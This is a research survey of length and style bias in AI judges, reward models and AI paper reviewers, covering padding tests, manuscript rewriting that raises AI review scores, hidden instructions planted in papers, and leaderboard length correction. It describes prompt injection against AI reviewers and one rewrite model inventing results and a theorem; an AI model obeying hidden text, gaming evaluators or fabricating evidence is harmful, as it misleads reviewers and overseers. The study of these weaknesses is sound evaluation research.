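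King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI with stronger human reviews. Their 134 human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on draft papers, and 88 percent of the authors who answered a survey rated their review as high or very high quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 drafts. An AI judge from another company ranked the AI review above the human one in 87 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the aspect judged. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that three former journal editors, who didn't know which review was which, also preferred the AI review in most of their 30 judgments, which covered only ten pairs of reviews.

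In one version of the test, the AI followed the same instructions as the human reviewers, who had to write at least one and a half to two pages. This set the same minimum for both but didn't make the reviews equally long. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, to see whether the judge simply liked AI prose, and checked the claims in each review against the paper. The rewriting addresses style, but a rewritten review can still be much shorter than the one it is compared with. A direct test of length would compare reviews cut or padded to the same number of words.

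The check on claims is better evidence than any rating, because the AI reviews had about a third the rate of incorrect claims. Padding could lower the error rate per claim, since copying the abstract adds true but useless statements. But a review with the same number of errors would need three times as many claims to cut the rate to a third. Most of the difference in accuracy is therefore probably real, though it remains unclear how much of the editors' preference came from accuracy and how much from length.

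### Measures that are harder to pad

An alternative to counting words or asking for an overall rating is to count distinct points. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues designed such a count with the NeurIPS result in mind in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026). A language model rewrites the review as a list of self-contained items and sorts them into summary, strengths, weaknesses (including questions and suggestions) and other. The score is the number of items in the first three groups. Sentences about the same issue should be merged into one item, so a point made three times should count once.

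This count handles some of the NeurIPS tricks better than others. A repeated heading adds no item and a repeated summary should merge with the first, but an abstract pasted into the summary box could still add several items, because the count includes the summary. A reviewer could also inflate the count by splitting one objection into four or adding trivial ones. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that their measures, like any other, can be gamed. The ten pairs of NeurIPS reviews would make a good test, because a padding-proof measure should give both versions of a review the same score.

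They pair the count with averages. One model scores how easily the authors could act on each criticism, and another scores how clearly it refers to a specific part of the paper. Vague filler lowers an average, but so does a minor point worth making. Their overall score weights six measures equally, one of which is length in characters, so padding still raises it. The overall score correlates fairly well with human ratings, at 0.5 to 0.8 for one set of raters. Given the NeurIPS trial, that is weaker support than it looks, because a score that rewards length will agree more with people who favor longer reviews.

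Planting errors in papers is a way to test reviews without relying on human ratings of quality. The AAAI team made 783 altered versions of published papers, each with one deliberate flaw, and checked whether a review found it. The language model caught 43 percent of the flaws with a single prompt, and the full AAAI system caught 64 percent. Restating the abstract can't raise the detection rate, but listing many guesses might, so the test also needs to count false alarms. Human reviewers can do very badly on such tests. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

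## Experiments on length and repetition with AI judges and reward models

Researchers can run the padded-review trial on an AI judge without recruiting anyone. They lengthen an answer without adding anything new and check whether the judge rates it higher.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes mixed findings from earlier research on why AI judges prefer longer answers. One analysis argued that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information, while other work found that GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

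### The repetitive-list test

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is their set of 80 questions for chatbots, each with a follow-up. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. A judge failed if it rated the longer answer as better.

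GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3 percent), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7 percent). All three correctly declared a tie between two identical answers, so the reworded repetition caused the failures. With only 23 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-4's failure rate runs from about 1 to 28 percent.

Those judges are now obsolete. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, a newer but small model, by adding repeated sentences to good answers. KC showed the model each pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. The model chose the padded answer 7.5 percent of the time in English, 17.5 percent in Arabic and Swahili, and 25 percent in Hindi.

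This looks much better than GPT-3.5's result, but the test was easier. A sentence repeated word for word is easier to spot than a reworded list, and a tie counted as a pass even though the padded answer was worse. KC used only ten answers per language, so the gap between English (three bad verdicts out of 40) and Hindi (ten out of 40) could be chance.

### Expansion and truncation pairs

A judge that resists padding might simply dislike long answers. To check for this, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on two kinds of answer pairs. In 50 expansion pairs, a language model had elaborated on a short answer without adding new facts, raising the average length from 64 words to 178. In 25 truncation pairs, a full answer of about 485 words was paired with a copy cut to about 182 words, so the longer answer was more complete.

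The score on expansion pairs is the share of verdicts favoring the longer text minus the share favoring the shorter one. A judge that always declared a tie would score 0.

| Judge | Expansion score | Expansion score with step-by-step reasoning | Correct on truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
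| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

Both tests are needed to identify a good judge, which scores zero or slightly below on the expansion pairs and close to 100 percent on the truncation pairs. A judge that always picked the longer text would get every truncation pair right but score +1 on the expansion pairs. A judge that picked at random would score about 0 on the expansion pairs but get only half of the truncation pairs right.

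By that standard, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did well with the basic prompt, while the Llama and Gemini judges rewarded filler. The difference between the two groups is fairly large, but the order within each group is uncertain. Claude appeared to favor brevity by a margin of only six pairs out of 50, and GPT-4o by only two.

Another flaw is that in 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the longer text in them was the original answer, which may have contained something the rewrite dropped. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the filler, and judges may react differently to padding written by people or other models.

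The differences between model families also depend on the prompt. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step, GPT-4o's preference for long answers rose from −0.04 to +0.26, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored without reasoning. The same instruction raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58 to 65 percent. A developer who chose a prompt only for its agreement with people would therefore miss that it can also make a judge more generous to long answers.

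### Are the newest judges immune?

Soumik's runs date from the spring of 2025. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each judge, they correlated the length difference between two MT-Bench answers with the verdict. Every correlation was below 0.011, and they recommend that people validating judges give length bias less prominence, at least under standard instructions for comparing two answers.

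This is weak evidence that newer judges ignore padding. Norman and colleagues used existing answers, in which length and quality vary together, and did not pad any of them. Their list also includes all five of Soumik's judges. One of these, Llama 3.3-70B, has a correlation of 0.0011 in their study but favoured the longer text by 22 pairs out of 50 in the expansion test.

The correlations are also oddly small. Across 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, and any tendency for longer answers to be better should push it higher. This may be because Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and the two orders partly cancelled out in the calculation. They also switched off the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4, and reasoning moved GPT-4o towards longer answers in Soumik's test. They warn against concluding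 that the bias has gone.

Judges that score one answer at a time may be less sensitive to small amounts of padding. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10 and tested seven kinds of superficial change to the answers. Changes meant to raise the score, such as adding a few explanatory or transitional phrases, had little effect on average. But changes meant to lower it, such as adding a note that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful, caused large drops.

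That is compatible with the results from pairwise comparisons. Adding a few phrases is far less padding than nearly tripling the length, and a slight preference that would decide a direct comparison may not change a score on a ten-point scale.

### Removing length from a reward model

Reward models also score one answer at a time, but on a continuous scale, so even a slight preference shows up. *One Bias After Another* tests whether reward models rank a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above a wrong one, both when the correct solution is concise and when it is verbose. A language model solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one wrong solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then lengthened the correct solutions to an average of 477 words.

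They also tried to remove the influence of length without retraining anything. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the score from that list. The researchers averaged the representations of the verbose correct solutions and subtracted the average for the concise correct ones. Scaled to unit length, the result is a direction, p, that separates long answers from short ones. For any answer with representation h, they then computed

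h − (p · h) p

and scored that instead. The term p · h measures how far the answer lies along the length direction, so the subtraction removes that component and leaves the rest unchanged.

The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, before and after the removal.

| Reward model | Concise correct, before | After | Verbose correct, before | After |
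|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has the classic bias toward longer answers. It did no better than chance when the two solutions were about equally long, but chose the correct one 84 percent of the time when it was the longer. A test in which the correct answer was always longer would have ranked DeBERTa first. Removing the length direction eliminated the bias, but the resulting model couldn't do the task.

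The four newer models instead penalize verbose solutions. AllenAI-Llama preferred a wrong solution to a verbose correct one 44 percent of the time. The models' developers had curated the training data to stop them rewarding length, and seem to have overcorrected. Removing the length direction recovered most of the lost accuracy for three of the four and hardly affected their accuracy on concise solutions. The gain for Skywork-Llama was too small to distinguish from chance.

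AllenAI-Llama gained the most on this test, but removing the length direction made its picks worse on open-ended prompts. For these prompts, the researchers estimated a new length direction from long and short answers, and had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers before and after removing it. They compared the two sets of picks using the AlpacaEval benchmark's length-adjusted win rate. The picks made after the removal won between 51.5 and 54.4 percent of the time for the other four models, but 46.2 percent for AllenAI-Llama, significantly less than half.

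A likely reason is that the open-ended direction contained more than length. In the mathematics test, the long and short solutions had the same content. The open-ended direction came from the longest and shortest of 64 different answers, which probably also differed in how much they covered. Removing it could weaken a reward model's ability to recognise a complete answer.

The benefits in mathematics also shrank when the reward models were used to choose among 64 ordinary solutions, with average accuracy rising only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. All of the improvement came from DeBERTa, and the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. The scores from those four models had almost no correlation with length among these solutions to begin with, so there was little to correct, and the weakness found with deliberately lengthened solutions rarely mattered in ordinary use.

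Xu and colleagues found some evidence that such directions affect scores rather than just correlate with them. Inside AI judges, they found a direction for each kind of superficial change to an answer. Pushing a judge's internal state along one of these directions changed the scores of unaltered answers, while an equal push in a random direction had roughly a tenth of the effect. However, they estimated the directions from cases where the change had already moved the score by at least two points, so the experiment shows how a bias works when it occurs but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

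### Where reward models and human raters disagree

All these tests assume that padding doesn't improve an answer, but some readers may find a longer explanation easier to follow. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people to judge the same pairs as the models.

They used a language model to exaggerate one feature of an answer, such as its length or its jargon, and then had the model rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other. Because both had been through the model, a judge that merely liked its prose would have no reason to favour either. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

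The four reward models in the study chose the longer version 60.1 percent of the time on average, while people chose it only 33.7 percent of the time. The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent for people. They also chose vague answers, which touched on many topics without saying much about any, about 61 percent of the time, and their choices on vagueness differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs. Across all the features, including flattery, the models' choices differed from people's on 39.4 percent of pairs.

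Reward models and people also disagreed about jargon on more than 50 percent of pairs. If they had chosen independently at their two average rates, they would have disagreed on about 48 percent. The reward models' choices on this feature therefore had no useful connection with what people preferred.

Structure is the exception. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose the version laid out as a list 89.5 percent of the time, and people did so at about the same rate. But in Soumik's experiment, four of five AI judges chose text with headings and bullet points over plain prose in 73 to 97 percent of 30 pairs, while two human annotators did so only 57 percent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues had more raters and more pairs, and Soumik's two annotators agreed with each other barely more than half the time. Many readers may therefore share the preference for lists, at least for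 short factual questions.

The human verdicts on length are also noisy. Judging by the agreement figures, all three raters agreed on only about one length pair in six. A two-to-one majority could easily go the other way with different raters, which inflates the measured disagreement with any model. But the overall gap between 60 and 34 percent is too wide for this noise to explain.

At NeurIPS, people rated padded reviews higher, but here they mostly rejected the longer text. The reason may be that the NeurIPS evaluators saw only one version, whereas these raters saw both side by side and could notice that the longer one added nothing. Differences in the tasks and the people could also explain the result. If side-by-side viewing is the reason, platforms that collect ratings of single items are more vulnerable to padding than those that collect comparisons.

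The reward models may have learned to favor these features because they occurred together with others in the training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time, possibly because experts use more jargon and also give better answers. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to score jargon itself highly, although people dislike it when the answers are otherwise the same.

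Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by further training on pairs in which the rejected answer exaggerated the feature. The share of longer versions chosen fell by about 15 points, but disagreement with people over length fell by only 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. The first measure can fall without the second because a model may choose the longer answer as often as people do, but in different pairs.

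### What a fixed test set can show

Testing a judge on a fixed set of pairs can prove that it rewards a particular kind of padding, but not that it is safe from padding in general, because writers can try other kinds. Even GPT-4's low failure rate on the repetitive list offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each padded version of an answer had an independent 8.7 percent chance of beating the original, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 60 percent with ten versions and nearly 100 percent with 64. The real chances are lower because versions of the same answer tend to fail together, but training a chatbot on a judge's scores amounts to the same kind of search on a much larger scale.

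A result on one test set also doesn't establish a judge's length bias in general. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that an earlier generation of the Skywork reward models favoured longer answers to everyday questions. The newer generation gave lower scores to long mathematics solutions, but on a broad benchmark of mixed tasks its scores still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This may be partly because the longer answers were better. A developer who saw only the mathematics result might train the model to reward length more and make it worse at other tasks.

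Another weakness of public test sets is that developers can train on them. Soumik has released all the pairs, and a judge trained to declare a tie on them would get a perfect expansion score without necessarily recognising filler any better elsewhere. The score would then be another unreliable proxy. New pairs, with filler from several writers, make the test harder to game.

Fixed sets are more dependable for comparing two versions of the same judge, because the questions and filler stay the same. This let Soumik detect that asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it score padded answers higher.

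## Tests of whether AI paper reviewers reward presentation over science

Much of a paper's text reports no findings. The abstract, introduction and discussion explain what the work means and why it matters, and authors can rewrite them without running another experiment. Several teams have tested whether AI reviewers give higher scores to papers that are merely longer or better presented.

### Longer papers and higher ratings

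In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) had three AI reviewing systems assess 1,000 papers, and sorted the papers into six groups by length. Longer papers were more likely to get a positive rating, most clearly from two of the systems.

This is only a correlation, because the papers' authors chose how much to write. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that longer papers may contain more detail, and ten extra pages may well include another experiment. Human decisions follow a similar pattern. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) collected 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main language technology conferences. The rejected papers were much shorter on average, with lengths spread almost evenly between 4,000 and 9,000 words, while many of the accepted papers had around 7,500. An AI reviewer that copied the human decisions perfectly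 would also seem to prefer long papers.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues gave the three systems only the title, abstract and introduction of each paper, leaving out the methods, the results and most of the text. Average ratings hardly fell, from 5.34 to 5.11 in one system, 3.41 to 3.36 in another and 5.82 to 5.76 in the third. If these systems rewarded length for its own sake, ratings should have fallen much further.

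The experiment suggests that the front of a paper largely determines its score, but the systems may instead have given most papers a similar, middling score whatever they contained. Ye and colleagues noticed that the reviews listed strengths and weaknesses in much the same tone for good and bad papers. The reviews came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Three other models from that period also gave the introduction alone more than 95 percent of the full paper's score.

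### Rewriting papers while keeping the science

In 2026, four teams changed the text of papers while trying to keep the science the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues made the smallest change in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, rewording only the abstract, about 3.5 percent of the text. They used 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI.

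Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, allowed much more rewriting. Their system could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and could rephrase the descriptions of methods and results. It could not change the data, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results. It revised each paper for up to eight rounds, using the AI reviewer's comments, and kept the best version.

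Hatzel and colleagues made ten rounds of cosmetic edits, such as clarifying or reorganising a passage. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, instead had a language model rewrite the whole paper once in response to an AI review. The rewrite had to keep all figures and tables and stay within about 5 percent of the original length, so extra length can't explain much of its effect.

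| What changed | Papers | AI reviewers | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract only | 80 | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini | Papers with a statistically significant rise over eight reviews, using the best of three rewordings | About 38% |
| Framing and wording, over several rounds | Over 500 | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini | Papers whose average over three reviews rose by at least 1 point out of 10 | 75.1% (average gain 1.21) |
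| Cosmetic edits, over ten rounds | 984 | Qwen3.6-35B | Papers whose score in a single review went up or down | 36% up, 22% down |
| Whole paper, rewritten once | 60 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average change in score out of 10 | +0.45 |

The percentages can't be compared directly, because each team defined success differently. The 36 percent in *Review Arcade* is the easiest to misread, because AI reviewers often give a different score when they read the same paper again. Hatzel and colleagues measured this by having their reviewer reassess the unedited papers. Scores rose for 27 percent of them and fell for 28 percent. Compared with this baseline, editing increased the share of papers whose scores rose by only about 9 percentage points and reduced the share whose scores fell by about 6. The effect is real but small, at a fifth of a standard deviation. It was larger for papers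 that human reviewers had rejected, with scores rising for 42 percent and falling for 19 percent.

Chance has less influence on the abstract-only result. With a significance level of 5 percent and three rewordings to choose from, at most 15 percent of papers should succeed by luck, but 38 percent succeeded. However, the reported gains of 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini are averages over only the papers that succeeded, so the typical paper gained less.

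Li and colleagues also report that they could raise the AI ratings of more than half of the papers that originally scored lowest. Some of that may be luck too, because a paper can land in the lowest group when its first reviews happen to be harsh, and it would then tend to score higher the second time even if nobody changed it.

Rewording abstracts had a weaker effect on published journal papers. Li and colleagues used their strongest method to reword the abstracts of 20 papers from *Nature Communications*. Scores rose significantly for four papers with Gemini and for one with GPT-5.4 mini. At a 5 percent significance level, about one in 20 would be expected to do so by chance. The effect may have been weaker because the abstract made up a smaller share of these longer papers, about 1.5 percent. The papers had also passed peer review, so they may have had fewer faults for a better abstract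 to hide.

Luck can't explain most of the much larger gain that Yang and colleagues found. Repeated reviews of the same paper typically differed by only 0.1 to 0.28 points. If the best of eight versions was chosen and scored using the same reviews, luck would add about a quarter of a point for the least consistent reviewer, whose scores rose by 1.47 points.

### Why some methods gained more

Yang and colleagues compared their method with three others on the same papers, using the same definition of success for all four. The table gives each method's average gain on the 10-point scale.

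| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper, after Baumann | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Repeated rewording of the abstract | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Repeated revision with a fixed set of edits | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| Repeated revision with edits chosen to answer the reviews | +1.53 | +1.02 |

The third row matters most for ordinary authors. That method wasn't designed to exploit the reviewer, and its edits weren't chosen to suit the criticisms, yet it achieved more than half of the full gain. An author who revises a paper several times with the help of an AI reviewer may get much of the benefit without trying to game the review.

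Authors usually won't know which model will review their paper. When Yang and colleagues had a different model review the revised papers, the average gain fell from 1.42 to 0.88 points. The gain ranged from 0.13 to 1.93 points across pairings of models. Li and colleagues found that rewording also succeeded less often with a new reviewer, but the papers that succeeded gained about as much as before.

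Hatzel and colleagues adapted Baumann and colleagues' instructions, removing the parts that could lead to more than cosmetic changes. Scores rose for 31 percent of papers and fell for 25 percent. They call the result non-significant because its p-value of 0.012 missed their unusually strict threshold of 0.001. It is better read as a very small effect than as a failure to reproduce the original finding. Their reviewer was also a smaller model that the original study hadn't tested.

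Yang and colleagues found that repeated rewriting raised the scores of papers with real gaps in their experiments, such as using only one dataset, but the scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5. Most of the gain came in the first few rounds. On the ICLR scale they used, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. The AI reviewers still gave some weight to missing evidence, and many weak papers would have fallen just short of acceptance.

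### Which edits raised the score

Rounds of revision that included a rewritten related-work section produced a new best version 49 percent of the time, and those that included an expanded discussion did so 45 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for all rounds. Rounds that included local polishing (28 percent) or a box setting out an algorithm (27 percent) did slightly worse than average. An expanded discussion and an algorithm box both make a paper longer, which suggests that length wasn't the main reason some revisions did better.

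This ranking is itself a correlation, because the system picked the edits, usually several at a time, and may have used some mainly on papers that were easy to improve. Testing each edit alone on randomly chosen papers would isolate its effect.

Yang and colleagues describe AI reviewers as easier to impress than to convince. A second AI model compared the reviews before and after each round. The reviews became more favourable about the paper's strengths in 86 percent of rounds, but their criticism became harsher in 32 percent. Criticism also became harsher in 16 percent of the rounds in which the overall score rose.

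One paper in the study had its score rise from 3 (reject) to 6 (just above the acceptance threshold). The first review criticized it for testing its method on only two datasets. The revised paper described them as "complementary data regimes". The new review repeated that phrase as a strength and softened the criticism, although there were still only two datasets. Both new weaknesses in that review were limitations that the revised paper had already acknowledged.

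Ye and colleagues had found the same pattern on a larger scale. In 500 papers that disclosed their own limitations, AI reviews matched those limitations 4.5 times as closely as human reviews did. Repeating a disclosed limitation isn't necessarily a mistake, since the authors may have named the right one, but it lets authors steer a reviewer towards minor problems they already know how to fix.

### How well the science was held fixed

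The claim that only the presentation changed needs checking, and it holds better for some of the experiments than for others.

Yang and colleagues had three people compare 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which. The raters judged that the scientific content was preserved in only 20 pairs. On a scale from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same), the experimental setup scored 1.93 and the method 1.87. The conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97, so the revisions had evidently changed what many of the papers claimed to have shown.

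Yang and colleagues are too generous in treating this as a difference in framing that leaves the science intact, because a paper's main claims are part of its science. But the changed claims don't by themselves justify the AI reviewers' scores. If a revision makes a stronger claim on the same evidence, a careful reviewer should give it a lower score for soundness. A higher score might be fair when the revision makes a more modest claim. The system did sometimes tone down claims that were too strong, but the audit doesn't separate the two cases.

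A more serious problem with the single rewrite is that it sometimes added scientific content. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of invented experimental results and another a new theorem. The study's average gain of 0.45 therefore combines a reward for better presentation with a reward for fabrication. A human reviewer who had only the paper might also have believed the invented results.

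Inventing evidence doesn't seem especially effective. When Hatzel and colleagues let the editing model do this, 36 percent of papers scored higher and 28 percent scored lower, a weaker result than cosmetic edits produced. The model may have refused to fabricate much, since it mostly elaborated on the methods. Its additions may also have contradicted the rest of the paper, and the reviewer may have detected this.

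The abstract-only experiment is the best controlled, because it left the methods, results and discussion unchanged. One of its three rewordings still deliberately strengthened the paper's claims, but another had to preserve the meaning exactly, and a language model checked that it did. The meaning-preserving rewording also raised scores, which is the best evidence in the four studies that wording alone can affect an AI reviewer.

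### The argument that clearer papers deserve higher scores

A natural objection is that good presentation is part of a good paper. Conferences ask reviewers to score it, and readers who can follow an argument can better see its merits. On this view, a paper that scores higher after a rewrite may simply have improved.

Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make papers more readable, but point out that their rewrites had no human oversight, added no real experiments and served the reviewer's preferences. They also found that the rewritten papers resembled one another more than the originals had, so widespread rewriting could make scientific prose more uniform. These are reasons to worry about the practice, but they don't show that the higher scores were undeserved. Some of the changes may have been improvements. On average, a rewrite added 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests",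 and removed 29, so the rewritten papers may describe their evidence more accurately.

Yang and colleagues point to the text of the reviews. In the two-dataset case, the reviewer credited the paper with broader evidence, a scientific judgement that clearer writing couldn't justify. The low success rate of ordinary polishing also counts against the objection. But they describe only one such misjudgement in detail, and a better discussion section can clarify a paper in ways that polishing its sentences can't. They concede that the same edit can be honest clarification or overselling, depending on whether it fits the underlying work.

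Li and colleagues collected separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, which most directly test whether reviewers were rewarding clarity. In the papers that gained, soundness and contribution scores rose more than presentation scores, even though only the abstract had changed. If reviewers were rewarding clarity, presentation scores should have risen most. The abstracts hadn't become more fluent either, and those from the most successful method were slightly less fluent.

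However, the fluency measure is a poor guide to clarity. It reflects how predictable the text is to an older language model, GPT-2 XL, so a string of clichés would score well. The most successful method aimed to make abstracts clearer as well as more persuasive, so some of its gain could be legitimate. The soundness scores are harder to justify this way, because a clearer abstract can help a reviewer understand a paper's claims but can't improve the experiments behind them.

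Hatzel and colleagues say the best test would be to have human experts score both versions of a paper, but none of the four studies did this. If experts scored the versions equally while the AI reviewer preferred the revision, the claim that the AI was rewarding clarity would be harder to defend. If experts also preferred the revision, the result would be less conclusive, because presentation sways people too, as the padded reviews at NeurIPS showed. Testing papers with a deliberately planted error would avoid this problem. If rewriting the abstract made a reviewer less likely to find the error, better writing could hardly justify the result.

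Yang and colleagues suggest having AI reviewers score soundness from the methods, experiments and results before they judge the writing. The abstract-only experiment indicates that a separate soundness score won't be enough, since its reviewers already gave one and it rose with the new abstract. The reviewer would probably have to score soundness before seeing the abstract.

### Hidden instructions and how conferences responded

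Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers more directly, by hiding text in their papers that tells the reviewer to be favourable. Software can read this text, but people can't see it. Baumann and colleagues cite a 2025 report in *Nature* on scientists who had done this. It is plainly gaming, since invisible text can't help a human reader.

In experiments by Ye and colleagues on early AI reviewing systems, hidden text raised the average rating from 5.3 to 8.0 in one system, from 3.4 to 6.3 in another and from 5.8 to 7.3 in the third. They also simulated a conference in which a manipulated AI reviewer wrote 5 percent of the reviews. About 12 percent of the papers in the top 30 percent dropped out of that group.

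Later tests found large differences between models. Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *MMReview*, built a benchmark from 240 papers in 17 fields and compared scores with and without a hidden instruction. With the instruction, the small model Qwen3-8B gave higher scores to 90 percent of papers. ChatGPT-4o gave higher scores to 36 percent and lower scores to 1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 gave higher scores to only 12 percent and lower scores to 26 percent, so the instruction was more likely to hurt an author than to help. Most models were harder to mislead when they received the paper's figures along with its text. Gao and colleagues left out the format in which models read only images of the pages, because the hidden words shouldn't be visible in those images.

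Conferences have responded by banning hidden instructions. Li and colleagues report that ICLR and the computer-vision conference CVPR treated them as a form of collusion in their 2026 rules. CVPR can reject a paper containing them without review, and ICLR holds both authors and reviewers responsible for such manipulation. ICML's penalties can extend to an author's other submissions and to those of co-authors.

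ICML 2026 also enforced its rules on reviewers, by putting watermarks in the PDFs it sent out to detect those who used language models after agreeing not to. Baumann and colleagues report that the conference flagged about 1 percent of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result, around 2 percent of submissions.

These bans don't cover the visible rewriting in the four experiments. ICML's rules let authors use language models to help write their papers, and a check for invisible text can't detect a reworded abstract. Baumann and colleagues put the cost of a full rewrite at about 25 cents, and Li and colleagues needed about a dollar and five minutes to optimise an abstract.

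## Statistical correction for length in votes, win rates and watch time

Leaderboard operators can use past votes to estimate the advantage that longer answers got from their length, then subtract it. They can't pad or trim every answer and have voters judge them all again. Builders of automatic benchmarks and video feeds make similar corrections.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site grew out of a research project at UC Berkeley, became LMArena, and is now called Arena.

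A simple count of wins would favour a model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. Each chatbot has a strength, β, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Two competitors of equal strength each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 1 in strength gives the stronger one a 73 percent chance. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. The published scores are these strengths converted to the scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points means a 64 percent chance of winning.

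Arena's *FAQ* gives the ease of adding further features as one reason for choosing this model. In 2024 the research group then running the site used this to correct for length, as it explained in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* The corrected formula has one more term:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ × z))

Here z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ, which is the same for all chatbots, measures how much each unit of that difference affects votes. Because the formula accounts for length separately, β estimates how well a chatbot would do against answers as long as its own.

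LMSYS calculated z by dividing the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), this gives 0.02, while for answers of 20 and 40 tokens it gives 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled z so that one unit is one standard deviation across all the votes. It added similar terms for headers, bold text and lists, and called the whole correction style control.

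*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, reports that the length coefficient, γ, was 0.2381 in April 2025. This means that when two chatbots are equally strong, an answer one unit longer wins about 56 percent of the time.

The number of words in a unit depends on the lengths of the two answers. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, an answer one unit longer would be nearly twice as long as its rival. The advantage from length would also be limited, because the difference in length divided by the combined length can't exceed 1. However long an answer was, it would win at most 69 percent of the time against an equally strong rival.

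A coefficient of 0.2381 corresponds to six extra wins in a hundred, or about 41 points on the leaderboard's scale. On a recent text ranking from Arena, only 35 points separated first place from eleventh.

### Which models fell after the correction

LMSYS introduced style control partly to answer users who wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The table shows how some ranks changed.

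| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Formatting made more difference than length for three of these four models, even though the length coefficient was about eight times as large as any formatting coefficient. This is because long answers also tend to contain more lists and headers. When the group left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because it now included some of the effect previously attributed to length. The length coefficient could likewise include the effect of something that nobody measured, such as accuracy.

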